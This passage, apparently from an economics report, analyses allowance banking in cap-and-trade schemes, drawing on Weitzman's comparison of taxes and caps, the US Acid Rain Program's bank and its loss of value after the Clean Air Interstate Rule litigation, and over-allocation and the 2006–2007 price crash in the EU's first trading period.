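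Suppose that, after the government has set its policy, the marginal cost of abatement turns out to be 12 higher or 12 lower than expected, with equal chances. Under a cap of 60, firms abate 40 tons either way, and the price is 52 or 28. Under a tax of 40, they abate 28 tons if abatement is expensive and 52 if it is cheap. Average abatement is still 40 tons, but its expected cost is 72 lower than under the cap. However, emissions now vary. If each extra ton raises the harm from the next one by *b*, this variation adds 72*b* to expected harm. The tax is therefore better if *b* is below 1, which is how much each ton abated raises the cost of abating the next. Martin Weitzman published this comparison of slopes in 1974, and economists still use it as a starting point.

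Now suppose the shocks in two successive years are independent, firms know both in advance, and there is no interest. If cuts are expensive in both years, or cheap in both, firms gain nothing by moving allowances between years, and a bankable cap works like a fixed one. If cuts are expensive in one year and cheap in the other, firms shift 12 tons of cuts into the cheap year, the price is 40 in both, and firms do exactly what they would have done under the tax. Each case has a probability of one half, so banking and borrowing achieve, on average, half of the tax's cost saving. If the harm depends on each year's emissions separately, they also cause half of the tax's extra harm.

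| Expected gain over fixed yearly caps, two years | Tax | Saving and borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Each year's emissions matter separately, *b* = 0.75 | 36 | 18 |
| Each year's emissions matter separately, *b* = 1.5 | −72 | −36 |
| Only the two-year total matters, *b* = 0.75 | 36 | 72 |
| Only the two-year total matters, *b* = 1.5 | −72 | 72 |

In the first two rows, the better of the tax and the fixed cap always beats a cap that allows saving and borrowing. Weitzman (2020) found the same result in a model where firms know their costs two full periods before regulators do, and concluded that treating banking and borrowing as an argument for caps can be misleading.

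In the last two rows, harm depends only on total emissions, which banking and borrowing leave unchanged. They therefore cut costs without adding harm, so they always beat fixed caps and often beat the tax too. Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, accordingly suggests allowing banking for pollutants that accumulate but not for those that do their harm immediately. Carbon dioxide is an example of the first kind and summer ozone of the second.

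Real programmes last for decades, restrict borrowing and expose firms to repeated surprises. Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer (2012), in *Prices versus quantities versus bankable quantities*, simulated such a programme 10,000 times with figures based on American climate policy. Allowances start at 6 billion tons and shrink by 3.4% a year, and firms may borrow at most one year's allocation. Fell and colleagues assume that the harm from an extra ton hardly depends on how much a country emits in a given year, which makes a tax close to ideal. They then examine how much of the tax's advantage banking can match.

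The answer depends mainly on how long the bank will last. While firms hold a bank, they can spread a cost shock over all the years until it runs out. If *s* more years remain after this one, and a share *k* of each shock carries over to the following year, the price moves by this fraction of the shock:

(1 + *k* + … + *k*^*s*) / (1 + (1 + *r*) + … + (1 + *r*)^*s*)

Fell and colleagues set *k* at 0.8 and interest at 5%. With 20 years to go, the fraction is then about 14%, so the price is almost as steady as under a tax. With five years to go it is 54%, and in the last year it is 100%, as under a fixed cap. (The formula assumes that everyone knows when the bank will run out. In the simulations nobody does.)

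Compared with fixed caps, banking gains $17 billion over the first 20 years and a tax gains $21 billion. Over 40 years, the tax's gain rises to $29 billion, but banking's stays at $17 billion because most of its benefit comes in the first 20 years. The 20-year figures change as follows under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Tax, $ billion | Bankable allowances, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 21 | 17 |
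| Borrowing of up to four years' allocation | 21 | 19 |
| Shocks do not carry over to later years | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Higher interest rate | 17 | 12 |
| Same total, issued in equal yearly amounts | 21 | 2.6 |

In the bottom row, the government issues the same total number of allowances but fewer in the early years, so firms have no reason to build up a bank. When costs rise unexpectedly, they have nothing saved and can borrow only a little. When costs fall, the price has to drop by more than 20% before saving is worthwhile, which rarely happens. Permission to bank therefore gives little protection against shocks unless firms already hold a bank for some other reason, usually because they expect the cap to tighten.

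### When the government can change the cap

In Fell and colleagues' model, the government sets the whole schedule of allowances at the start and never revises it. Real governments change their caps as they learn about costs and damage, and firms try to predict those changes.

Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, assume that the government acts on new information one period after firms learn it. Ignoring interest, suppose the government has issued 60 allowances for this year when everyone learns that a ton of emissions does 50 worth of harm, not 40. A tax would stay at 40 until next year. With allowances, firms foresee that the government will issue only 40 allowances next year, to bring abatement to 50 tons in both years. They therefore save ten allowances now, which raises this year's price to 50 before the government acts. In this model, a government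 that keeps updating the cap in this way gets the best possible result in every period, which it cannot do with a tax.

The mechanism also has to be able to lower the price. If a ton turned out to do only 30 worth of harm, the government would issue 80 allowances next year, and firms would need to use ten of them now. If firms had no banked allowances and could not borrow, this year's price would stay too high.

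It also requires firms to predict government policy correctly and the government to aim at the public good. In the published version (Pizer and Prest 2020), the choice between taxes and allowances depends on what policy changes firms expect, and more realistic assumptions about how governments set policy shift the preference back towards taxes. If firms expect lobbyists to win a looser cap next year, the allowance price falls immediately.

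Kuusela and Lintunen keep the usual ban on borrowing. In their model, the government sets each period's cap after seeing the previous period's costs but before seeing the next. It counts saved allowances towards the new cap, so it issues fewer new ones when firms have saved more. In a cheap year, firms save allowances because they expect a better price later, which creates a price floor and takes emissions below the cap. In an expensive year, they use all their allowances and the cap limits emissions. Kuusela and Lintunen find that this mixture of a tax and a cap can do better than either alone, without any trading ratio, when marginal harm and marginal cost change at similar rates. They find this for a pollutant whose harm does not accumulate, although Weitzman had found that banking and borrowing are never the best policy for that kind of pollutant.

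In this model, the number of allowances firms save today depends on the cap they expect tomorrow, so the government would like to announce a cap that encourages the right amount of saving. Once firms have saved, a different cap may be better, which gives the government a reason to break its promise. Kuusela and Lintunen therefore compare a government that can bind itself to a rule with one that chooses again each period. Banking is never worse than both a tax and a fixed cap when the government is bound by a rule, but it can be the worst of the three when the government is not, particularly if harm rises steeply with emissions and interest rates are low.

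## The Acid Rain Program's bank and its loss of value

For about ten years, companies in the Acid Rain Program saved allowances much as the theory predicts. The federal government then tried to tighten the cap, a court struck down the attempt, and the replacement rule left the saved allowances almost worthless.

The programme allowed banking but not borrowing. US federal regulations (eCFR) define an allowance as permission to emit up to one ton of sulphur dioxide "during or after a specified calendar year", but not before it.

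### Why companies saved

Congress wrote a lenient first phase (1995–1999) and a much stricter second phase into the same law, so companies knew years ahead that the cap would tighten. According to *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking* (Ellerman and Montero 2005), the working paper behind their 2007 article, the first phase covered large, dirty units. It gave them enough allowances to emit 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel, based on their fuel use in 1985–1987. From 2000, the second phase lowered the rate in this formula to 1.2 pounds and added smaller and cleaner units.

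In 1995 the first-phase units would have emitted about 9.1 million tons without the programme. The government issued an average of 7.6 million allowances a year, so the units needed to cut about 1.5 million tons. From 2000 it issued about 9.4 million a year to a much larger group, which would have emitted over 16 million tons, so the necessary cut rose to almost 7 million. (The 9.4 million includes bonus allowances and some for plants that joined voluntarily.) On these figures, the cost of removing one more ton would have more than tripled at the start of 2000 if companies could not bank. At any plausible interest rate, companies therefore saved money by making some of their cuts early and banking the allowances.

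So companies cut emissions early. Over the five years they received 38.1 million allowances, used 26.4 million and saved 11.65 million, or 30%. Ellerman and Montero estimate that the same units would have emitted 48 million tons without the programme, which means companies cut about 21 million tons, roughly twice the 10 million needed to meet the five-year cap.

The 48 million figure is based on the assumption that each generating unit would have kept emitting as much per unit of fuel as in 1993. But low-sulphur coal from the West was getting cheaper independently of the program, because Congress had deregulated the railways. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the resulting fall in freight rates. Using 1993 as the base excludes reductions at plants that had already switched coal by then, but includes reductions at plants that would have switched later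 anyway. Ellerman and Montero report that their method nevertheless gives results that track statistical estimates allowing for such trends. The size of the bank is more certain, since it depends only on allowances issued and emissions measured.

Forecasters had disagreed about how large the bank would be. In 1993 the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, expected 5 to 10 million tons. At the end of 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, projected 2 million. A consulting firm caused a small sensation in 1995 by predicting 15 million.

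### Testing whether the bank was too large

Many observers thought companies had banked too many allowances, and Ellerman and Montero had once thought so too. Analysts had expected allowances to cost about $250 in the first phase, but they sold for only $131 at EPA's first auction in March 1993, and the price fell below $70 in early 1996. By then companies had built scrubbers, which accounted for almost half the abatement in the first years, and signed contracts for low-sulphur coal. They seemed to have committed themselves to more cuts than they now wanted and to have no choice but to bank the spare allowances.

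To test this, Ellerman and Montero calculated the bank that companies would have built if they had minimised their costs, and compared it with the actual one. Their model follows Schennach's but adds growth in emissions and a change in the set of plants. If the bank runs out in year T, abatement in an earlier year t of the second phase, in millions of tons, is

A(t) = (U(T) − 9.4) · e^(−r(T − t))

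Here U(T) is what all the plants would emit in year T without the programme, and r is the real return that allowance owners require. The marginal cost of abatement is proportional to the amount abated, so abatement grows at the same rate as the price. In the first phase, abatement is 0.83 times the formula's value, because the first-phase units provided about 83% of the cuts once every plant had joined. T is then the only unknown, and it must be the year by which companies have used every allowance issued up to then.

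The answer depends partly on how fast companies expected emissions to grow without the programme, which is uncertain. Forecasts from around 1990 ranged from a decline of 1% a year to growth of 1.25% a year. Ellerman and Montero used growth of 0.65%, from an EPA forecast.

The other is the required return. In standard finance theory, this depends on whether an asset's price tends to fall when the rest of the market falls. Other swings in the price don't matter, because investors can spread that risk over many assets. Ellerman and Montero compared monthly returns on allowances with those on the S&P 500 share index from August 1994 to December 2003. When shares rose by 1%, allowances rose by 0.17% on average, with a standard error of 0.14, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. So owners should have wanted little more than the return on safe government bonds, which was about 3.5%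 after inflation in 1993–1996.

A bank simulated with a 4% return and 0.65% emissions growth closely matches the actual one through 1999. Ellerman and Montero conclude that companies banked about the right number of allowances.

The test is not very demanding, because both inputs have a range of reasonable values and the model could also have accommodated a somewhat larger or smaller bank. In an earlier version, *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, Ellerman and Montero remark that the right return in 1995 may have been nearer 3% than 4%, which would mean that companies saved too few allowances. They also suggest why others thought companies saved too many. Power companies probably judged allowances by the higher returns they required from power stations (one industry study used 6% for scrubbers), and at such a rate holding so many allowances looks wasteful.

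The model fits less well after 1999, when companies began to use their savings.

| Allowances withdrawn from the bank, millions | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, nothing changes after 1999 | 1.71 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| Model with actual interest rates | 1.71 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| Actual | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Falling interest rates explain part of the gap. Ellerman and Montero suggest that the rest arose because companies had come to expect that they would need more allowances later. Without the programme, emissions would have grown faster than even the high forecasts predicted, expensive natural gas was making coal more attractive, and members of Congress had proposed cutting the cap by about two-thirds. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess made after the fact, because nobody observed what companies expected.

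The proposals in Congress could have had the opposite effect, because some would have limited the use of old allowances under the new cap. If companies had expected such a law, they would have had good reason to use up their banked allowances before it took effect, and emissions would have risen just before the cap tightened. But emissions stayed smooth, and Ellerman and Montero found no support for the common fear that companies would use their banked allowances all at once.

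### Why wrong forecasts hardly affected the bank

Companies had expected to have to cut emissions far more than they did, so a distorted bank would not have been surprising. Ellerman and Montero used their model to test what happens if emissions without the programme start higher or lower than the two had estimated.

| Emissions without the programme | Allowance price in 1995 | Tons abated in 1995, millions | Allowances banked in 1995, millions |
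|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | $162 | 5.41 | 2.11 |
| As estimated | $107 | 3.57 | 2.09 |
| 20% lower | $54 | 1.81 | 2.15 |

The price and the amount of abatement vary threefold, while saving barely changes. Total emissions without the programme over the five years differ by about 32 million tons between the top and bottom rows, but the banks differ by only about 1 million allowances.

Ellerman and Montero call this property robustness and trace it to the plants that Congress put in the first phase. Companies save allowances because they expect cutting the last ton of emissions to cost more after 2000. If emissions without the programme are lower than expected, cuts become cheaper in both phases, and the effect on saving depends on how much the cost falls in each.

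Suppose first that the early plants' share of the possible cuts equals their share of emissions. The marginal cost then falls by the same dollar amount in both phases, say from $100 to $50 in the first and from $200 to $150 in the second. The gap is still $100, but the later cost is now three times the earlier one instead of twice. Since the price can rise only at the required rate of return, companies save more allowances to close this larger proportional gap.

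The Acid Rain Program's early plants produced 57% of the emissions but offered 83% of the cuts. As a result, when emissions without the programme are lower, the marginal cost falls by more dollars in the second phase than in the first. This narrows the gap between the marginal costs in the two phases and reduces the incentive to save allowances, which almost exactly offsets the first effect.

A programme that covers the same plants throughout does not have this property. With otherwise identical inputs, each million tons added to what plants would emit without the programme would lead companies to emit about 253,000 tons more in the first year and bank that many fewer allowances, whereas in the Acid Rain Program they would emit 49,000 tons less. Congress presumably did not choose the plants with this in mind, so designers of other programmes can't count on the same result.

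Robustness also requires companies to be able to change their plans. Many could cancel a switch to low-sulphur coal, though they could not undo a scrubber. Among the first-phase units, switching removed 2.2 million tons in 1995 and 3.6 million in 2002, while scrubbing rose only from 1.7 to 2.0 million. Ellerman and Montero infer that companies cancelled switching that would have removed perhaps one or two million tons when the price collapsed, and brought much of it back as the price recovered. The wrong forecast still cost money, because scrubbers accounted for about 45% of the reductions in 1995, when a share nearer 35% would have been cheaper.

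### The Clean Air Interstate Rule

By the late 1990s, officials knew that the health damage from sulphur dioxide justified deeper cuts, but the 1990 law gave EPA no power to lower the cap. President George W. Bush proposed a new law in 2002, but the bill failed in committee in March 2005. Two months later his administration tried to achieve the same thing by regulation.

The Clean Air Interstate Rule targeted pollution that blows across state borders. EPA's *Rule To Reduce Interstate Transport of Fine Particulate Matter and Ozone* found that 28 states and the District of Columbia contributed significantly to unhealthy air downwind. The rule kept the existing allowances but, according to Schmalensee and Stavins, would require plants in the affected states to surrender two additional allowances for every ton they emitted, which effectively cut the cap by two-thirds. Ellerman and Montero describe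 the proposed version as tightening the cap in two steps from 2010.

Companies could carry their banked allowances into the new programme, so the prospect of a tighter cap made those allowances more valuable. The price roughly tripled during 2004 and passed $1,200 in 2005. Fuel supply problems also contributed to the rise. Broken railway tracks interrupted deliveries of low-sulphur coal, and Hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged oil refineries and natural gas facilities. EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* lists bids for 367,434 allowances when 125,000 were on sale, including one at $1,700 per allowance.

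The price was already falling when North Carolina, several other states and some power companies sued EPA in June 2006. The states relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that requires each state to prevent emissions that interfere with air quality standards in any other state. Under the new rule, a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances from a distant plant and keep polluting. The states argued that the law did not allow trading to move the harm in this way, an effect that Chan and colleagues later measured for the original programme.

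On 11 July 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed and struck down the whole rule. The allowance price fell from $315 to $115 that day, so a company with 100,000 saved allowances lost $20 million on paper. In December the court let the rule stand while EPA wrote a new one. EPA had also revised parts of the Acid Rain Program in the same package, and EPA's *Rulemaking To Reaffirm the Promulgation of Revisions of the Acid Rain Program* readopted those changes to prevent disruption.

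EPA finalised the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in July 2011. The rule divided the states into two groups, gave each state its own limit and restricted trading across state lines. It also had its own allowances, and in a compliance table for the second group, EPA counts only those with vintages from 2015 onwards. A power company in a state with a tight limit had to cut its emissions however many old allowances it held.

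EPA's yearly auctions show how far the price fell. The agency offers 125,000 allowances for immediate use and another 125,000 that companies can use only after seven years. It is not allowed to set a minimum price (EPA, 2026). The table gives the lowest winning bid for allowances for immediate use.

| Auction | Price | Rule changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $273 | EPA proposes a tighter cap |
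| 2005 | $703 | EPA adopts the interstate rule |
| 2006 | $860 | States and power companies sue |
| 2008 | $390 | The court strikes the rule down in July |
| 2009 | $70 | The old rule remains until EPA replaces it |
| 2012 | $0.56 | EPA has finalised the replacement |
| 2023 | $0.04 | |
| 2026 | No bids | |

According to EPA's *2023 SO2 Allowance Auction*, the power company Prairie State Generating bought 70,000 allowances that year for $2,800, and another 52,000 went unsold. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* records no bids, even for allowances that first become usable in 2033.

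### What remained of the savings

The old allowances remain valid, and each still covers a ton of emissions under the Acid Rain Program, but other rules now force plants to emit so little that hardly anyone needs one.

This does not undo the benefit of the early cuts. In the late 1990s, the plants emitted 11.65 million tons less than the cap allowed, and people downwind breathed cleaner air in those years. The plants emitted some of that tonnage later, as banking permits. They emitted 10.2 million tons in 2004, more than the yearly cap of 8.95 million, and did not get down to that level until 2007. Companies did not respond to the price collapse by sharply increasing pollution, and emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010. If some saved allowances are never used, the early cuts they represent are permanent.

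The savers, however, carried the risk that Congress, EPA or a court would change what their allowances were worth. Someone who bought an allowance for $70 in early 1996 and sold it near the peak got back about 17 times as much, while someone who bought near the peak and held on lost almost everything. Skill at predicting cleanup costs had little to do with either result.

Ellerman and Montero's finding that allowances carried almost no market risk is consistent with such losses, because it concerns only whether allowance prices move with share prices. Their data also end just before the price rose sharply. An investor who owns many other assets can absorb an adverse court ruling, but a power company that has saved allowances instead of building a scrubber is much more exposed.

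Schmalensee and Stavins warn that the collapse may have damaged confidence in future emissions markets. This would weaken the main advantage of banking, because companies have less reason to cut emissions early if they expect a regulator to devalue the allowances they save.

Emissions are now far below the old cap. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) gives 852,000 tons for 2022, 93% less than in 1995. The cap still allows 8.95 million tons a year, so at that level of emissions about 8 million new allowances go unused every year. Two years of this add more to the surplus than companies saved in the whole first phase. EPA still issues allowances decades ahead, and its calendar includes a deadline for recording those for 2056. In the replacement programme's second group of states, companies held about 3.5 million banked allowances after covering a year's emissions of 73,572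 tons, enough for another 47 years at that rate.

Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, reports that sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025, as the plants generated more electricity. The Acid Rain Program does not restrain this increase, because its cap is more than ten times the 2025 emissions. The Trump administration has begun to withdraw some of the later limits on power plants. If it removed those that keep sulphur dioxide low, the old cap would permit a large rise in emissions even before anyone used banked allowances.

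## Over-allocation and price collapse in the EU's first trading period

In the EU's first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, almost every government said at the start that unused allowances would expire at the end. The price of an allowance fell from about €30 in April 2006 to €0.02 at the end of 2007. American power companies, by contrast, lost the value of their saved allowances through a court ruling and a new regulation that few of them could have predicted.

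### How governments set the caps

Each of the EU's 25 governments wrote a national allocation plan, in which it set the number of allowances for its country and divided them among installations. The European Commission could accept a plan or demand cuts. The EU's cap was the sum of these plans, about 2.1 billion allowances a year, and nobody chose that total for the EU as a whole.

The plans were due on 31 March 2004, less than six months after the trading law took effect. Convery, Ellerman and De Perthuis (2008), in *The European Carbon Market in Action*, write that perhaps the biggest problem was the lack of emissions data for individual installations. Governments had estimated national emissions from energy statistics, which do not show how much carbon dioxide a given cement works emits. So they asked the companies for their figures, and most supplied them voluntarily.

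Companies knew that their free allowances would depend on the emissions figures they reported. Ellerman and Buchner (2006) point out in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* that this gave companies a reason to choose the higher figure when they were in doubt. Officials compared the figures with other information, and companies had an interest in stopping their competitors from exaggerating, but there was little time for checks. AI developers would have a similar reason to exaggerate if a regulator based risk budgets on developers' own estimates.

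Governments also had to forecast emissions for 2005–2007. They planned only small cuts, so small forecasting errors could cancel them. If a government wants a 2% cut but its forecast is 3% too high, it hands out about 1% more allowances than companies would need even if they cut nothing. Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006), in *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II*, note that models had tended to predict emissions growth that did not happen.

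Each government also had reasons to be generous. Suppose it adds 10 million allowances to its plan when the price is €20. Its companies gain €200 million, while the EU's total supply grows by only 0.5%, so the price hardly moves. The extra emissions do the government little harm, because the EU countries' targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, applied only from 2008. According to Graichen and Graichen's *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (2007), business associations also put governments under strong pressure. Most governments gave industry as many allowances as they expected it to need and imposed any shortage on power stations, which face little competition from outside the EU.

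The Commission made 15 countries reduce their plans. Ellerman and Buchner put the total reduction at 290 million allowances over the three years. (Convery and colleagues describe the same figure as annual, which is probably a slip, since it would be about 14% of the cap.)

Bad data was only part of the reason governments handed out too many allowances. They had much better data when they wrote their plans for 2008–2012, but Neuhoff and colleagues found that under these plans they would again hand out too many to keep the price anywhere near its earlier level. This time the Commission cut the proposed caps by an average of 10.5%.

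### The crash of April 2006

During 2005 nobody knew the installations' total emissions. Power companies began buying allowances immediately, while many companies with spare allowances did not sell. High natural gas prices encouraged power companies to burn more coal, which increased their demand for allowances. The price of an allowance rose from about €8 in January 2005 to between €25 and €30.

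On 21 April 2006 the trade newsletter Carbon Market Europe ran a guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low". Four days later the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their installations had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allowances covered. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia reported similar surpluses, and Spain's shortage was smaller than traders had expected. The allowance price fell from €29.20 at the close on Monday 24 April to €13.35 at the close on Friday. It reached €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA (2006), a British professional body for environmental managers, and then settled near €15 until late September.

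The Commission published the full figures on 15 May. Ellerman and Buchner's count, which includes later corrections, shows a surplus of about 4% for 2005. The last column of the table gives Graichen and Graichen's average for 2005 and 2006. All figures are in millions, and a minus sign means emissions exceeded allowances.

| | Allowances, 2005 | Emissions, 2005 | Surplus, 2005 | Average yearly surplus, 2005–2006 |
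|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 20.9 | 18.6 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −9.5 | −17.2 |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −36.4 | −41.2 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −10.8 | −12.6 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | 19.1 | 23.1 |
| Czech Republic | 96.9 | 82.5 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| All countries | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | 81.3 | 60.2 |

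Graichen and Graichen's figures imply that emissions rose slightly in 2006, to about 2,026 million tonnes. Convery and colleagues give a combined surplus of 118 million allowances for 2005 and 2006, and subtracting the 2005 surplus leaves around 40 million for 2006. These surplus figures exclude most of the allowances that governments had set aside for new plants and auctions. Counting a third of the three-year reserves towards 2005 doubles that year's surplus to 8%.

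Industry held almost all of the surplus.

| Sector, yearly average 2005–2006 | Allowances, millions | Emissions, millions of tonnes | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | 1,456 | 1,462 | −0.4% |
| Cement and lime | 188 | 178 | 5% |
| Iron and steel | 167 | 136 | 18% |
| Oil refineries | 159 | 150 | 6% |
| Pulp and paper | 37 | 30 | 19% |
| Glass | 22 | 20 | 11% |
| Ceramics | 18 | 15 | 18% |

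Power and heat look balanced only because the figures combine a shortage of 53 million allowances a year at plants in the 15 older member states with a surplus of 47 million at plants in the ten newer ones. The steel figure is partly an accounting effect. Some steelworks pipe waste gas to power stations, which burn it and report the emissions, while the steelworks receive the allowances. Graichen and Graichen calculate that correcting for this reduces the Belgian steel industry's surplus from 37% to 5%.

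### Over-allocation or abatement

A surplus can come from over-allocation, abatement or both. If a company would have emitted 100 tonnes without the programme, receives 105 allowances and emits 98 tonnes, it has seven surplus allowances, five from over-allocation and two from abatement. The published data show only allocations and actual emissions, so splitting the surplus requires an estimate of what the company would have emitted without the programme.

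Ellerman and Buchner looked for signs of over-allocation in how each country's surplus was distributed among its installations. In a normal market, some installations cut emissions and sell allowances to others, so a country should have many installations with a surplus and many with a shortfall. Their "net ratio" divides a country's overall surplus by the combined surplus of the installations that had one. Lithuania's ratio is close to 1, because only three of its 100 installations had a shortfall. Germany's is about 0.45. They presume over-allocation when the ratio is above 0.6. The countries above that threshold had received 29% of all allowances, and their combined surplus was about 100 million allowances.

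The ratio can mislead, as they acknowledge. Denmark's ratio was 0.99 in 2005, but the government handed out 40% of its three-year total of allowances that year, and heavy rain let Scandinavian hydroelectric plants replace some coal and gas. The summer of 2006 was dry, and Danish power stations ran short of allowances.

To estimate abatement, Ellerman and Buchner started from the 2,078 million tonnes of emissions that companies had reported for the years around 2002. They projected these emissions forward to 2005 using each country's economic growth and how fast its emissions per unit of output had recently been falling. This gave 2,150 million tonnes, about 144 million more than the installations actually emitted.

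That estimate depends on figures that companies had reason to inflate. It also implies that Eastern European installations cut their emissions by 12% and Western ones by only 5%, even though delays in setting up national registries had kept many Eastern companies out of the market. Ellerman and Buchner therefore calculated that the abatement would disappear if the figures were exaggerated by 5% in the West and 12% in the East, or 6.4% overall. The table adds a case halfway between the original estimate and zero abatement (figures in millions, rounded).

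| Exaggeration in the reported figures | Emissions in 2005 without the programme | Allowances above that level | Abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,150 | −62 | 144 |
| About 3% | 2,079 | 9 | 72 |
| 6.4% | 2,014 | 74 | 8 |

All three rows are consistent with the same surplus of 81 million. Ellerman and Buchner thought exaggeration of 6.4% unlikely and put abatement between 50 and 200 million tonnes. They called the middle case "not unreasonable" but arbitrary. The journal version, *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008), extended the analysis to 2006. Convery and colleagues report its estimate of abatement as 50 to 100 million tonnes a year.

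Some direct evidence of abatement comes from power stations. Convery and colleagues report that German power companies shifted from lignite to hard coal, which emits less, and that British coal stations produced less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. Ellerman and Buchner suggest that abatement may have contributed to the price crash. Traders had known the number of allowances since mid-2005, so they must have been surprised by the level of emissions. They may have overestimated what companies would emit without a carbon price, or underestimated how much companies would cut.

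Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used a statistical model of historical industrial emissions to estimate what emissions would have been without the programme. Over the three years, they found over-allocation of about 280 million allowances and abatement of 247 million tonnes. They also found that emissions in some places were a total of 73 million tonnes higher than they would have been without the programme, possibly because companies were unsure about future rules and hoped that higher emissions would earn them more free allowances. The net reduction is 174 million tonnes, or 58 million a year, near the bottom of Ellerman and Buchner's later range.

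An earlier version of the same study, *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* by Di Maria, Anderson and Convery, reached a different conclusion. It put over-allocation at 376 million, abatement at 107 million tonnes and the increases at 119 million tonnes, a net increase in emissions of 12 million tonnes due to the programme. The two net results differ by 186 million tonnes, which is only about 3% of three years' emissions but enough to turn a reduction into an increase. All these studies find substantial over-allocation. Some abatement probably occurred too, but any estimate of its size depends on a baseline that could easily be wrong by a few per cent.

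### Why the price fell to zero

After the crash, an allowance still cost around €15 for several months. The following winter was warm, which reduced demand for heating, and traders came to accept that the surplus would last. The price fell below €1 in February 2007 and ended the year at €0.02. Meanwhile, allowances for 2008 traded between €12 and €25.

The two prices could diverge this far because companies could not carry allowances from 2007 into 2008, although they could save them within the first period. Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European carbon prices and banking restrictions*, explain that governments banned the carry-over because they were worried about their Kyoto targets. A tonne avoided in 2007 did not count towards the target, but a tonne emitted in 2008 with a saved allowance would have counted against it, so governments would have had to find matching cuts elsewhere,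 for instance in transport or housing. France and Poland at first planned to allow some banking, but they dropped the idea while negotiating their second plans, and the Commission confirmed the ban for both in March 2007.

Under such a ban, the last price of the period has to be either very high or close to zero. If companies together hold even slightly more allowances than they need, owners of the spare ones will accept almost any price because the allowances are about to expire. If companies hold slightly too few, some will have to pay the penalty (€40 per tonne in the first period) and also hand over a 2008 allowance for each missing one. To avoid this, they would pay up to €40 plus the price of a 2008 allowance.

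Before the end of the period, the price reflects how likely traders think a shortage is. Alberola and Chevallier use a ratio that the economists Ellerman and Parsons proposed in 2006, where P(2007) and P(2008) are the prices of allowances for delivery in December of each year:

probability of a shortage = P(2007) / (40 + P(2008))

If a 2008 allowance costs €20, a first-period allowance is worth €60 in a shortage and nothing in a surplus. A price of €30 implies a 50% chance of a shortage, €15 implies 25%, and two cents implies one in 3,000. These figures ignore interest and any extra return that traders want for taking risk. The size of the expected surplus affects the price only by changing this probability, so if traders are certain of a surplus, the price falls to zero whether the surplus is 1% or 10%.

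In the first phase of the Acid Rain Program, companies left 30% of their allowances unused, and the price stayed well above zero because they could use them later. In the EU, a surplus of about 3% in the first two years was enough to make allowances almost worthless.

### Did the banking ban cause the low prices?

Most early accounts attributed the low prices mainly to over-allocation, and to a lesser extent to early abatement and falling gas prices. Alberola and Chevallier argued that the banking ban was a further cause. Using daily price changes from July 2005 to May 2007, they tested whether the price rose at the interest rate, as Hotelling's rule predicts when firms can save allowances freely. They also tested whether price changes were related to the shortage ratio, energy prices and the official letters in which France and Poland discussed their plans with the Commission.

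The price did not follow Hotelling's rule, and Alberola and Chevallier conclude that the ban kept the market from working efficiently. But the rule can fail without a ban. A 2006 study they cite, by Helfand and colleagues, rejected it for American sulphur dioxide allowances, which companies could save without limit.

Their more direct evidence is a statistically significant link between price changes and the French letters, though they found no such link for the Polish letters. However, the French coefficient is positive, which means prices rose more, or fell less, around the time of the letters. If news of the ban had pushed prices down, the coefficient should be negative. The shortage ratio is also a weak test. It is calculated from the price of first-period allowances, so it would tend to move with that price whatever the cause.

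The timing suggests that news about supply and demand caused the crash. Most governments had announced the ban by 2005, and the price still rose to €30. It then halved within days when countries published their emissions. The price of 2008 allowances also dropped sharply, even though they were not about to expire. The French letters came months later, between September 2006 and March 2007.

The price would not have fallen to two cents without both the surplus and the ban on banking. With unlimited banking, a trader could have bought an allowance in December 2007 and sold it a few weeks later for the price of a 2008 one, so the two prices would have been nearly equal. If allowances had been scarce under the ban, the price would have risen sharply. Using data up to December 2007, Chevallier (2008) argues in *The European carbon market (2005-2007)* that the ban adds to the other explanations.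 This more modest claim is convincing, although the paper's regressions are not.

The ban weakened the incentive to cut emissions. A company that bought cleaner equipment in 2006 and so needed fewer allowances could not save the spare ones for the second period, when they would have been worth far more. Convery and colleagues think little abatement took place in 2007.

However, the ban also kept the first period's surplus from loosening the second period's cap. Graichen and Graichen calculate that, after adjusting for newly covered installations, the cap for 2008–2012 was about 133 million tonnes a year below average emissions in 2005–2006, or 665 million over five years. If carried over, the surplus of 118 million from 2005 and 2006 alone would have covered almost a fifth of that gap. Whatever remained of it at the end of 2007 expired. From 2008 companies could carry allowances into later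 periods, so the next, much larger surplus did not expire in the same way.

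## The EU's carried-over surplus and the Market Stability Reserve

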